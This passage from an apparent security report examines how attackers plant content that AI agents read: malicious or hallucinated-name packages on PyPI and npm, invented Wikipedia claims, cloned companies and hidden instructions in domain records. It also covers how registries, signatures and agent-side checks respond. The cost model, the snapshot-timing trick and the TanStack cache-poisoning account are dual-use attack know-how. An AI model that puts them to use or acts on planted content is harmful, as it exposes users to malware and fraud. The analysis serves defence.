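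npm has another check for stolen accounts. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it from a trusted device. A project can set up its automated system so that it can only add versions to the queue. A thief who controls that system then can't release anything alone. Projects have to opt in, so the protection is missing wherever maintainers haven't bothered.

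Scanning can't catch some attacks, even with more computing power. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* says that npm, in partnership with Microsoft, also runs packages to look for new kinds of malicious behavior, but that it can't detect dependency confusion. That attack depends on a public package sharing its name with one in a company's private index, which npm can't see.

### Reports, quarantine and removal

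PyPI relies mainly on reports from users and security researchers. It says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66 per cent within four hours and 92 per cent within 24 hours. The slowest took four days.

These are good figures for an index with a small staff, but they cover only the time PyPI takes to handle a report. A malicious entry is also available before anyone reports it. The malicious release of LiteLLM, a package with millions of weekly installations, was reported after 1 hour 19 minutes. The package that stole Amazon cloud credentials stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years, presumably because nobody had noticed what it did.

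A spam campaign in 2025 falls between these extremes. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) lists 1,525 projects with no code inside, the first of them published on 26 June. The administrators learned of the campaign twelve days later from someone working with Claude Sonnet 4, which had recommended installing a project that didn't exist. The projects were harmless, but PyPI suspects they may have been a rehearsal for an attack.

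Once a report arrives, an administrator can quarantine the project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a quarantined project stays in the database, but nobody can easily install it and its owner can't change it. An administrator can later restore or delete it. Previously, PyPI's main option was deletion, which is practically irreversible, so a mistake could do lasting damage to an honest project. PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored one, after its owner removed obfuscated code that broke the rules.

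Checking a report usually takes little time. PyPI's *Safety and security engineer year in review* (2024) says that administrators resolved more than 90 per cent of cases within 24 hours, and that over 95 per cent of those took less than a minute of work. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for someone to be available. At the end of 2024, PyPI had one full-time security employee, and volunteers covered many nights and weekends.

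Automatic quarantine is meant to shorten the wait between the first report of a malicious package and its quarantine. Under PyPI's 2024 outline, two reports from trusted researchers would trigger it, as would one from a trusted researcher and one from an ordinary user. PyPI used automatic quarantine against the malicious Telnyx release in March 2026, but it took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM, which 13 users had reported.

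npm follows a similar routine. According to npm, its security team confirms the report, removes the package, puts a placeholder under the same name and publishes a warning. npm's *Security holding package* is one such placeholder, 342 bytes in size, with a note that the original contained malicious code. PyPI often prohibits the name instead. Both methods stop another attacker from taking it over, but an agent will notice a difference. On PyPI the install command fails, while on npm it succeeds and delivers an empty package, so the agent may not discover the problem until its code doesn't work.

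Removal can also fail to happen. OpenSourceMalware says that thousands of packages that credible researchers have reported are still on npm.

### Replacement accounts

Removing malware quickly achieves less if the attacker can return under another name. Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* describes an attacker whose script created a new PyPI account and uploaded the same malware again, usually within an hour of each removal. The attacker then updated projects on GitHub to refer to the new package name. This went on until PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new accounts, which also kept legitimate users from signing up.

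PyPI has made it harder to create accounts in bulk. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) lists bot tests, email verification, changes to two-factor setup and rate limits on requests. PyPI has also required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024. But a user who passes these checks has shown only that they control an email address and a second device or program. In the 2025 spam campaign, spammers created 207 accounts in four hours, or about one every 70 seconds.

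PyPI responded to that campaign by banning addresses from the email provider inbox.ru. It had already banned Microsoft's outlook.com and hotmail.com in 2024 for similar reasons. Such bans are crude because millions of people use Outlook and very few of them attack package indexes. By late 2026, PyPI had begun checking each address's reputation instead and was accepting Outlook addresses again.

A stronger identity check, such as a passport scan, would exclude some honest developers, including those with good reasons to publish under a pseudonym. More than 130,000 projects joined PyPI in 2025, and reviewing each for just one minute would take about 2,170 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. A reviewer can confirm an expert's malware report in a minute, but finding well-hidden malware without such a report takes longer.

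### Wikipedia's volunteers

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and on the English edition the change usually appears at once. Volunteers called recent-changes patrollers watch a running list of edits, and editors can follow particular articles. Software estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, which helps patrollers decide which edits to check first. A program called ClueBot NG automatically undoes the most obvious vandalism, often within seconds.

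Administrators can protect an article that attracts repeated abuse. Semi-protection, the mildest common form, limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. An attacker can meet that requirement with a little patience. Stricter levels require a longer record, but administrators generally apply protection only after abuse has started, so an obscure article is rarely protected.

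Since August 2025, English Wikipedia has also let administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody checked it, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. The rule covers whole articles and relies on such visible signs of carelessness.

These checks miss entries like the invented 6 Nimmt! championship. Stoner added a polite paragraph about it to a Wikipedia article that few people were watching. It cited a model-written press release on another website, where Wikipedia's rules don't apply. The paragraph stood for more than a year because nobody checked the source.

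Stoner proposes a more specific test that looks for a recent addition citing a single source whose domain is about as new as the edit. A program could make that comparison from public records. The test would also flag honest additions about new organizations, which often have new websites, so it would work better as a prompt for human review than as an automatic block. An attacker could evade it by buying an older domain.

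Wikipedia could hold edits for approval instead. The German edition does this for newcomers, whose changes most readers don't see until an experienced editor has looked at them. Edits queue up when volunteers are scarce, so a newcomer who corrects an error may wait a long time for the correction to appear. Open editing also lets readers fix false statements. Someone removed Stoner's paragraph within minutes of learning about it, without asking anyone's permission.

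### Company filings

Companies House can query or reject a filing before publishing it, and since 2024 it has looked more closely at proposed company names. Its *Our new powers in action* (2025) says the agency now queries or refuses names that could falsely suggest a connection with an established business. If a company already on the register has a misleading name, the agency can order the company to change it and impose a new name if the company doesn't comply.

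The agency used these powers against the cloned restaurant companies. It identified 786 suspected clones that had joined the register between December 2023 and February 2024. As in typosquatting, many had names that differed from the real ones by a single character or punctuation mark. The agency removed companies from the register and also changed the names of 929.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 also lets the agency reject names that contain computer code. Sam Pizzey, who registered the DROP TABLE company, told The Stack that the real solution was for the data's users to handle it securely, and wondered how staff would recognize a malicious name.

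The biggest change for an attacker is that new directors have had to pass an identity check since November 2025. Each false company now needs a real person who has passed the check or a way to cheat it. Criminals in Northern Ireland got around this by paying people for their details. That still costs money, takes time and creates a witness, unlike signing up to PyPI with a new email address.

Removal seems slower at Companies House than on PyPI. The false loan forms of 2024 were still online about a month after the first filing, even though the affected banks and companies had good reason to complain. Companies House has to be careful about deletions because the register is a legal record, and removing a true filing could harm a company or its creditors. Its case for light checks at registration is the number of companies it handles, with more than 800,000 joining the register in the year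 to March 2026. Most founders are honest, and many need a registered company before they can open a bank account or sign a lease.

### Maps and discussion forums

OpenStreetMap requires an account but no approval, and an edit goes live as soon as a contributor saves it. Other volunteers then use tools that flag suspicious changes, such as mass deletions or offensive names. The Data Working Group, a small group of volunteers, can block accounts and undo damage. Antisemitic place names added in August 2018 lasted less than two hours. A misplaced delivery entrance might last for years, because only someone who knows the building would notice.

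Open editing lets volunteers record footpaths, new streets and damaged roads that no authority has surveyed. If edits had to wait for approval, the map would be of little use to rescuers after an earthquake.

In April 2026, Google began using its Gemini model to screen proposed Google Maps place names and block social or political commentary before it becomes public, according to Android Authority's *Google Maps taps Gemini to crack down on political vandalism* (2026). Blackmailers flood businesses with bad reviews, and Google also said it would tell users when it had temporarily blocked new reviews of a business because of such a flood.

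Android Authority gives no error rates. The new check on names is meant to catch political commentary, so it would miss false opening hours or a scammer's phone number in a photograph. Scammers were still adding such photographs five months later. Google could hold every change until the business confirmed it, but some businesses would never answer, and customers are often the first to notice that a shop has closed.

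On Reddit, volunteer moderators set each community's rules. After moderators of supplement forums reported manipulation, at least one forum changed its moderation in 2026. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the new rules or measure their effect.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long a planted comment would survive on Reddit. They expect that an attacker would have to post repeatedly in heavily moderated forums and would find niche forums easier. They cite Corsi and colleagues, who found that communities with well-developed institutions correct misinformation more often, while some others keep upvoting unreliable material. A forum can't simply ban recommendations from strangers, because people visit it to read them.

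### What one entry costs

The table compares what it takes to plant one entry in each registry. The labour figures are rough estimates, except in the Wikipedia row, which uses Stoner's figure of twenty minutes, including the time spent making the website. The survival column combines published figures with single cases, so its rows aren't equally reliable.

| Entry | Fee | Account or identity | Labour | Time to appear | Survival |
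|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI package | None | Email address and two-factor login | Minutes, plus writing the code | Almost at once | Usually under a day after a report; years without one |
| npm package | None | Email address | Minutes, plus writing the code | About five minutes | Six minutes to six weeks before the 2026 scan |
| Wikipedia edit with its own source | $12 for a domain | None for most articles | Twenty minutes | At once | Seconds for vandalism; over a year for Stoner's edit |
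| UK company | £100 | Director with a verified identity | An hour or so | Usually within a day | Weeks to years |
| OpenStreetMap edit | None | Email address | Minutes | At once | Under two hours for an obvious case; unknown otherwise |
| Google Maps edit | None | Google account | Minutes | After automatic screening | Unknown |
| Reddit comment | None | Reddit account | Minutes | Usually at once | Unknown |

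Neidle gave £100 as the price of setting up a company in March 2026. It is the highest fee in the table, but it would hardly deter the fraudster behind Harlow Mill, who hoped to collect £8,400 from a single invoice. If one such company in 84 succeeded, the payment would cover the fees for all of them. A verified identity probably costs more and is harder to reuse after Companies House exposes a fraud.

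An attacker must first find the package names that models invent. Churilov estimates that running as many prompts as the 2026 study did would cost about $1,160 in model fees. The study found 2,282 different names, so each costs about 51 cents. Names that every model invents are more valuable. Outsiders could register 53 of those on Churilov's earlier list, so each of these costs about $22. Someone who needs only one name could stop much sooner and pay far less.

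### The cost of one influenced answer

A cheap entry is still a bad investment if nobody reads it. The number of agent outputs that an entry influences is roughly

N = a · T · λ · e · m

Here a is the chance that the registry accepts the entry, T is the number of days it stays online, and λ is the number of relevant queries that agents receive per day. The exposure rate e is the share of those queries that return the planted text to the agent, and m is the share of exposed outputs that the text changes. If the entry costs c, each influenced output costs c/N.

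These factors follow the five steps from planting to harm. The factor a represents insertion, and e represents exposure. Survival is a length of time instead of a probability, because an entry that stays up longer reaches more agents. The factor m combines the last two steps, acceptance and action.

Suppose an attacker pays $12 for a domain and plants a recommendation on a topic that agents get 100 questions a day about, and the recommendation stays up for three days.

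| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Assumed |
| T | 3 days | Assumed |
| λ | 100 queries a day | Assumed |
| e · m | 0.307 | Measured by Zhang and colleagues for Co-STORM, with one altered search snippet |
| c | $12 | Stoner's domain |

The result is N = 1 × 3 × 100 × 0.307, or about 92 influenced outputs, at a cost of 13 cents each. This excludes Stoner's twenty minutes of work, which would add $10 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour and raise the cost to 24 cents per output.

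The example combines a price from one attack with a success rate from another, so it gives only an order of magnitude. An influenced output is a report that mentions an invented business, and most readers won't buy anything. The success rate also comes from a test of an older model in which the text always appeared in the search snippet. At the 10 per cent rate from the supplement test, the same entry would influence 30 outputs, at a cost of 40 cents each.

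Because T and λ are multiplied together, an obscure subject can be as good a target as a popular one. If agents receive one relevant question a day and the entry stays up for a year, as Stoner's did, the entry influences about 112 outputs. Volunteers who concentrate on busy articles protect more readers per hour of work, but they leave obscure articles open to this kind of attack.

### How removal and identity checks change the result

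N, the number of outputs the entry influences, is proportional to how long the entry stays up. If a moderator deletes it after four hours instead of three days, it influences about five outputs, at a cost of $2.35 each.

Search engines can strengthen the effect, because an agent that relies on search can't find a new comment or edit until it is indexed. If indexing takes one day, the three-day entry is findable for two days and influences 61 outputs, while the four-hour entry influences none. Direct lookups and package installations have no such delay, so moderators of those registries have less time to remove an entry.

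Removal is much less effective against an attacker who can replace the entry. Suppose moderators remove each copy after four hours and a script puts it back an hour later, as in the case Veracode describes. The entry is then online for four hours in every five. Ignoring search delays, it influences about 74 outputs over three days, compared with five if the attacker can't replace it.

An identity check helps most here. If it turns away four of every five attempts, a falls to 0.2 and the expected number of outputs falls from 92 to 18, at 65 cents each. If the attacker instead buys a usable identity for an assumed $100, all 92 outputs are still possible, but they cost $1.22 each. The attack may remain worthwhile in both cases. The bigger gain comes from banning the account, which also makes the identity useless, so removal after four hours limits the damage to about five outputs. Registries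 that ask only for an email address don't get this benefit.

### Why copies lengthen the time online

T can continue after the registry removes an entry. If an agent reads a downstream copy, T ends when that copy drops the entry. The Stack counted dozens of websites and databases that take details from Companies House alone.

Some copies add new entries continuously but are slow to process deletions, which lengthens T for every planted entry they receive. Even if a registry removes an entry after four hours, the average time online is about 15 days if half of all agents use a copy that keeps it for 30 days. The entry in the example would then influence about 460 outputs, at less than three cents each.

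Other services replace their whole copy on a schedule, such as monthly. An entry that is online for four hours at a random time has only about a 1 in 180 chance of being in the next monthly copy, but if it is, it stays there for a month. On average, the copy therefore shows the entry for the same four hours. An attacker who knows the schedule can put the entry online just before the copy is made, so that it stays in the copy for the full month every time. The operator can prevent this by copying at unpredictable times or by leaving out entries that are only a few days old.

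Registries can also announce removals in machine-readable form. PyPI (2025) publishes a project's quarantine status through the interface that mirrors and installation tools already use, so a mirror can block the package without waiting for its next full update. Each mirror operator still has to write software that checks the status and acts on it.

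## Signatures and other proof of where an entry came from

An agent that reads a downstream copy of a registry can't tell from the text alone whether the copy matches the original. A digital signature can let it check. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a linked public key. Software reduces the entry to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

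An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made. For example, it can record that a file with a given hash came from a particular build of a particular version of a project's source code. A package signature alone shows that somebody approved the file, but not how the file was made.

Neither can prove that the content is true or harmless. A signature on a false address proves only who supplied the false address.

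### How a package gets its attestation

For years, PyPI let developers upload signatures made with keys they managed themselves. It later found that neither it nor users could verify many of them, according to its announcement of attestations (PyPI, 2024). Developers also published with long-lived tokens, and attackers stole such tokens in the Nx attack and with the first Shai-Hulud worm.

Trusted publishing replaces these tokens with proof of which program is asking to publish. On PyPI and npm, it works roughly as follows for a project on GitHub:

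1. A maintainer tells the index which GitHub project, and which automated release workflow within it, may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed note that names the project and the workflow.
3. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and shows an identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the workflow.
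4. The workflow signs the attestation and throws the private key away. Sigstore's public log keeps a permanent record of the signature.
5. The index checks the workflow's identity against the maintainer's settings and accepts the package.

Nobody has to store a private key, so there is none to steal later. A project can also search the public log for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

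PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that it can't verify. Projects that use trusted publishing and PyPI's standard GitHub tool produce attestations without extra work, according to Sigstore. npm introduced its version of attestations, called provenance, in 2023 and trusted publishing in July 2025. Ten months later, attackers disproved GitHub's (2025) claim in the announcement that trusted publishing's credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

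These attestations identify the publisher but not the registry that delivered the package. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) finds that, of the package indexes it compares, only NuGet and Hex also sign as the registry, and that NuGet's installer doesn't require this signature by default. This gap matters for dependency confusion, in which the installer gets a package from the wrong index.

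### Old copies and unsafe builds

A package's signature remains valid after flaws are found in the package, so a mirror can keep serving the old version and it will still pass signature checks. The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to catch this. The registry signs a list of its current files and a short statement identifying the latest list. That statement expires quickly, often within a day. An installer stops if it receives an expired statement or a list older than one it has already seen. TUF also divides the signing among several keys and can require several people to sign the most important changes, so one stolen key isn't enough to take over the registry.

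Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own public keys. In 2020, Python's developers accepted a plan to use TUF on PyPI, but PyPI still had not deployed it five years later.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals with an earlier stage, the building of the package. At Level 1, a package has a record of how it was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't influence another or reach the signing keys. npm's provenance meets Level 2, according to the SLSA project itself (SLSA, 2026). At that level, a user still has to trust everyone who can influence the build.

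### How many packages have attestations

PyPI reports that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025 and that 17 per cent of that year's uploads included an attestation. The share of packages with attestations is much lower. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent had an attestation or a similar record, depending on the registry. Most packages are small or abandoned, while active projects upload often and are more likely to have adopted the new system.

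*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024, a group that better reflects the software people actually use.

| Registry | Evidence of origin | Share that has it |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Provenance on at least one release | 43% of packages |
| PyPI | Attestation on at least one release | 40% of packages |
| crates.io | Trusted-publishing record, without an attestation | 13% of packages |
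| RubyGems | Sigstore signature | 5.9% of releases |
| Maven Central | Sigstore signature | 0.1% of releases |

Maven Central requires a conventional signature on every file, so nearly all its packages are signed. But the signature only shows that a particular key signed the file. Anyone installing the package needs another way to find out whose key it is.

An installer that required attestations would have to refuse most packages, so the standard tools, pip and npm, install packages that lack them. npm has a separate command for checking attestations, but an agent that runs only the ordinary install command skips that check.

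### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development tools, in about six minutes. One of the packages is downloaded 12.7 million times a week, according to VentureBeat. The attack began a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud, named after the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the advisory on the attack, records that npm accepted the packages through TanStack's genuine trusted publisher. The attackers got in through a workflow that measured the size of proposed changes. It ran outsiders' code inside the trusted project, so the attackers only had to propose a change. They didn't steal an npm token or change the release workflow.

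The attackers' code then altered a shared cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages to save time. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the attackers' code from that cache. That code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

Each attestation accurately named TanStack's own project, the usual release workflow and the main branch, because that workflow had been running. A check for the expected publisher would have passed, but the attestation couldn't show that the workflow was also running somebody else's code.

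VentureBeat reported that every malicious version had a Level 3 attestation. SLSA disputes this, because the builds shared a cache and could reach the identity token, both of which Level 3 forbids. It argues that a true Level 3 service would have blocked the attack. That is probably true for this method of attack, but even a perfectly isolated build will package malicious source code if a maintainer approves it.

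The malware stole credentials and spread much as the 2025 worm did. It also disguised where part of its code came from. The packages listed an extra dependency whose address began with tanstack/router, the name of the real project, but the code was in the attackers' own copy of that project. GitHub serves code from a project and all its copies under the same address, so the attackers didn't need write access to the original. An agent that inspected the dependency could easily have mistaken it for TanStack's work.

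Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Within 48 hours it had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI, by a count that VentureBeat cites. Cleanup was slower because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only mark those versions as unsafe and ask npm's security team to remove the files.

Other attackers have since published malware with valid attestations. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) describes an attack on 1 June that hijacked a release system and compromised 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool appeared with valid provenance in August. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing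 in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September.

Attacks that come through a project's own trusted publisher are still a minority. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, counting only established packages that attackers had taken over. Of 4,229 malicious versions, 119 (2.8 per cent) had come through this route. The true number may be higher, since those 119 versions belong to only 46 packages and the TanStack and Red Hat attacks alone involved 74.

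### What the attestations still helped with

Investigators used TanStack's attestations to find the workflow runs that had published the malware. Both runs had failed because a test step caught a problem, but the packages had already been published. SLSA points out that an alert for any package published during a failed run would have detected the attack within minutes. Ordinary tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded.

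Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations let responders trace the malicious activity during and after a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Two malicious versions came through the project's own workflow. The attackers uploaded two more with a stolen token, and those lacked the attestations that users could expect from the project.

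A missing record of where a release came from can also help reveal an attack. The Mini Shai-Hulud attackers published a malicious version, 2.4.6, of AI company Mistral's Python package. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package*, the project's source code had no matching version, and the project's release workflow had never run for 2.4.6. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the whole project. Attestations also help against impostors, because someone who publishes a package under a misleading name can't produce one from the real project's repository.

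A more ambitious check is to rebuild the package from its published source code and compare the result with the published package. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would have differed from the malicious one. But the comparison is useful only if legitimate packages usually match their rebuilds, and Solarin and colleagues found that many don't.

Researchers tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically and compare them with the published versions, ignoring harmless differences such as dates. For npm packages without attestations, 50.9 per cent of the attempts produced something to compare, and 52.9 per cent of those matched, so the check worked for about 27 per cent of packages. For npm packages with attestations, it worked for about 53 per cent.

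Most of that advantage didn't come from the attestations. When the researchers ignored the attestations and guessed the source version from other clues, the success rate for the same npm packages fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that adopt attestations also tend to have tidier release processes. The most common reason for a mismatch was a slightly different version of a build tool, which an attestation doesn't usually record. A registry that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise many false alarms.

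### How GitHub and npm responded

GitHub runs both npm and the service on which TanStack built its packages, so it could close parts of the route the attackers had used. GitHub says it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache in June 2026. That month, its standard tool for fetching code also began blocking outsiders' code in the most commonly exploited situations, though project owners can switch this protection off.

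npm also began freezing the most important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to object. And since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping packages up to date, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

The most relevant protection against a hijacked workflow is npm's optional approval queue, which would probably have delayed all 84 TanStack packages. In August, however, InfoQ (2026) described its adoption as uneven.

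Trusted publishing doesn't necessarily block older ways of uploading packages either. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, advised critical projects not to rely on it yet. A package on npm could still accept uploads made with tokens, and an attacker who took over a maintainer's account could turn trusted publishing off. crates.io lets projects refuse token uploads.

npm's Trusted Publishing system can also have flaws. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reported one in October that had exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

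### A security fix that looks like an attack

Attackers with stolen tokens often can't reproduce a project's usual attestations, so an installer can refuse any release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has offered this check as an option since November 2025. Santos-Grueiro tested the check on 12 stolen-credential attacks reconstructed from public reports. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases and missed the other 24 because those packages had no earlier attestations to compare against.

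But the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past pnpm's check, because it tests whether evidence exists, not whether it names the right project. In most cases, they could have done this by attaching valid provenance from a repository of their own.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With the option on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install, and 14 of those failures came from a single version of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week. Its maintainers had fixed a security flaw in the current version and then published the same fix by hand for people on an older version. That release had no provenance, so pnpm blocked it as a possible takeover.

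Registry records can't always distinguish an attacker's release from a maintainer's. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular tool for web requests, and published version 0.30.4 without provenance. The maintainers had published 0.30.3 from the same account, also without provenance. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found in the registry's records was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have kept.

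Waiting was more effective than comparing evidence. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41. The rule on weaker evidence is therefore most useful against attacks that go unnoticed for more than a day.

### Signed company records

Company registers can sign their records too. EU law requires registers to authenticate the electronic copies and extracts they supply, usually with an electronic seal. The seal guarantees that the document came from the register and matches what the register holds, but not that the register's information is correct.

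An agent that accepted only signed records could trust a fraudster and ignore an accurate correction. The fraudster behind Harlow Mill Flour could obtain a signed extract for the company and attach it to the invoice. The signature would be valid and the name and address would match, even though the address belongs to a miller who has nothing to do with the company. The same agent would ignore the edit that corrected a Wikipedia article by removing Ron Stoner's invented 6 Nimmt! championship, because the edit had no digital signature.

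A signature is still useful against a forged or altered copy. The chance that an extract describes an honest company is

P(honest) = P(extract is genuine) × P(company is honest, given a genuine extract)

In an earlier example, 5 per cent of the companies an agent looked up were fraudulent. If fraudsters also forged 1 per cent of the extracts the agent receives, the chance that an extract is genuine and describes an honest company is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. Checking signatures perfectly raises that chance to 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent are genuine records of fraudulent companies, which signature checks cannot remove.

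An agent that connects directly to a register's website gets much the same assurance as a signed extract would give, because the encrypted connection confirms that it has reached the register's server. It loses that assurance when it uses a data vendor or an unofficial tool. The vendor's connection is just as secure, but it only proves that the data came from the vendor.

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI), a signed digital version of the ordinary Legal Entity Identifier, is designed to show who is acting for a company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the identifiers, authorizes issuers, which check a company and its representatives before giving the company a credential. The company can then give credentials to the people or programs that act for it. Someone who receives an invoice from one of them can follow the signatures back to GLEIF.

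The fraudster couldn't present the real miller's vLEI, so an agent that already knew the miller's identifier would detect the impersonation. With a new supplier, the agent would have no known identifier to check against. A dishonest company might also obtain its own vLEI, just as EULERM Ltd, a suspected scam, obtained an ordinary LEI. Only about 3 million organizations worldwide have an LEI, and a small flour supplier probably doesn't.

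GLEIF has promoted vLEIs as a way to identify AI agents, but agents seem to use them only in trials. There is no sign that widely used agents check either vLEIs or signed extracts before paying a supplier.

### Edit histories in encyclopedias

Each Wikipedia article has a history that lists every edit with its time, the account that made it and the exact words that changed. Tools such as Who Wrote That? can trace a passage to the editor who added it. Editors don't digitally sign their changes, so readers have to trust Wikimedia to keep this history accurate.

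An account name may reveal little about the person behind it, but the edit history can still show a pattern. For 6 Nimmt!, the history would have shown that one editor added the championship in a single edit and that nobody else had worked on the passage.

Software can retrieve an article's edit history through Wikipedia's public interface, and Wikimedia's paid service for businesses includes signals about the reliability of recent edits. Ordinary search tools don't retrieve the history automatically, so an agent that reads an article through a search engine usually receives only the text. Some agents could look up the history if a user asked them to, but a downstream copy of the article may not include it.

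### Signed domain records and names for agents

DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system. The owner of example.com signs its records, the operator of .com vouches for the owner's key, and the managers of the system's root vouch for .com. This prevents an attacker from substituting a false record on the way to the user.

Only about one in twenty .com domains uses DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name records. Agents don't generally check these signatures themselves. The check normally happens in a resolver, the server that looks up domain names for other computers, so an agent may still benefit from it, but many resolvers don't check the signatures either.

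DNSSEC wouldn't stop the attacks on domain records described earlier. If an attacker puts a hidden instruction in a text record of their own domain, the signature on it will be valid. Somebody who buys an expired domain can also create valid signatures for its new records.

Several proposals would build similar systems for agents, so that one agent can confirm which company runs another before it shares data or money. The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025 and developed further by the domain company GoDaddy, ties an agent's name to a web domain and a certificate. It records registrations in a public log that nobody can change without being detected.

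Website certificates offer a good precedent for a public log of agents. Chrome accepts a website's certificate only if it appears in public logs, which lets a company discover certificates that somebody else has obtained for its domain. A log of agents could expose impostors in the same way if the company monitors it and the impostor uses the company's own domain. An agent registered under a lookalike domain would still have a valid entry. For now the idea is mostly a design, because the leading agents don't routinely check such a log before dealing with another agent.

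## Checks an agent can make before it acts

Whoever builds or runs an agent can add checks between what it reads and what it does. Most work against only one kind of planted content. Package checks keep out malicious code, a second source can expose a false fact, and separating data from commands stops hidden instructions. Limiting what the agent may do reduces the damage from all three kinds of content.

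### Names, ages and sources of packages

The simplest package check is to look up whether the name exists in the index. This adds little, because an install command already fails if nobody has registered the name. Once an attacker registers it, both the lookup and the installation succeed. At least 23 of the names that models suggested in Churilov's experiment had belonged to malicious packages, and all would have passed this check while the malware was online.

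A package's age and author say more, but they rarely settle the matter. The filter that Hillah and colleagues built treats a package as suspicious if it first appeared within the past 180 days and names no author. It starts from the assumption that three in ten such packages are bad, and updates this as people review them:

estimated risk = (3 + packages confirmed bad) ÷ (10 + packages reviewed)

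If a reviewer clears the first package, the estimate falls from 30 to 27 per cent. An agent that blocks packages above 50 per cent would install it without asking anyone, while one that asks a person about anything above 20 per cent would stop. The starting figure is the researchers' judgment, not a measurement. An old package with many users may still be unsafe. One such package stole Amazon credentials for more than three years.

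Bagmar and Saraf combined several checks in a program of about 400 lines that intercepts Claude Code's install commands before they run. It checks whether the package name exists, how old the package is, whether its name is suspiciously close to a known one, where the package comes from, and whether the version has published flaws. It also looks for package sources hidden in project files and settings. If any check finds a problem, the program blocks the installation.

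The program caught 10 of the 11 attacks it was built for, including the hidden indexes that most agents had missed and the flawed versions that every agent had installed. It missed the error message recommending an extra package, because that package was real, but the agents had refused that one in every run.

The name and source checks falsely flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, including tomli, which is one letter away from toml. But the researchers tested the program only on attacks they had designed it to catch. It also doesn't inspect commands that install a project's whole list of packages without naming any.

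### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. It works because people usually find malicious releases of popular packages quickly. A strict one-day wait would have kept out most of the stolen-credential releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, and a seven-day wait would have kept out all but one. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a similar count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

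pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a default wait of one day before a new release can be installed, but Santos-Grueiro found that pnpm installs the new release anyway when no older one fits the request. A newly registered package has no older release, so an agent that asks for an invented name would presumably still get the attacker's code. If the wait is set explicitly, pnpm enforces it even when no older release fits.

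Waiting can also cause problems. In July 2026 an automated build failed because it needed a version of caniuse-lite that was less than five hours old, according to Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures*. The project used caniuse-lite only through another package, and new versions of caniuse-lite appear almost daily. Delaying a security fix is more serious, which is why GitHub's Dependabot exempts security fixes from its waiting period. An attacker can't easily exploit that exemption without getting a false security advisory published.

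Few projects chose to wait before updating while Dependabot's cooldown setting was optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had turned it on within ten months. Most of those chose a seven-day wait.

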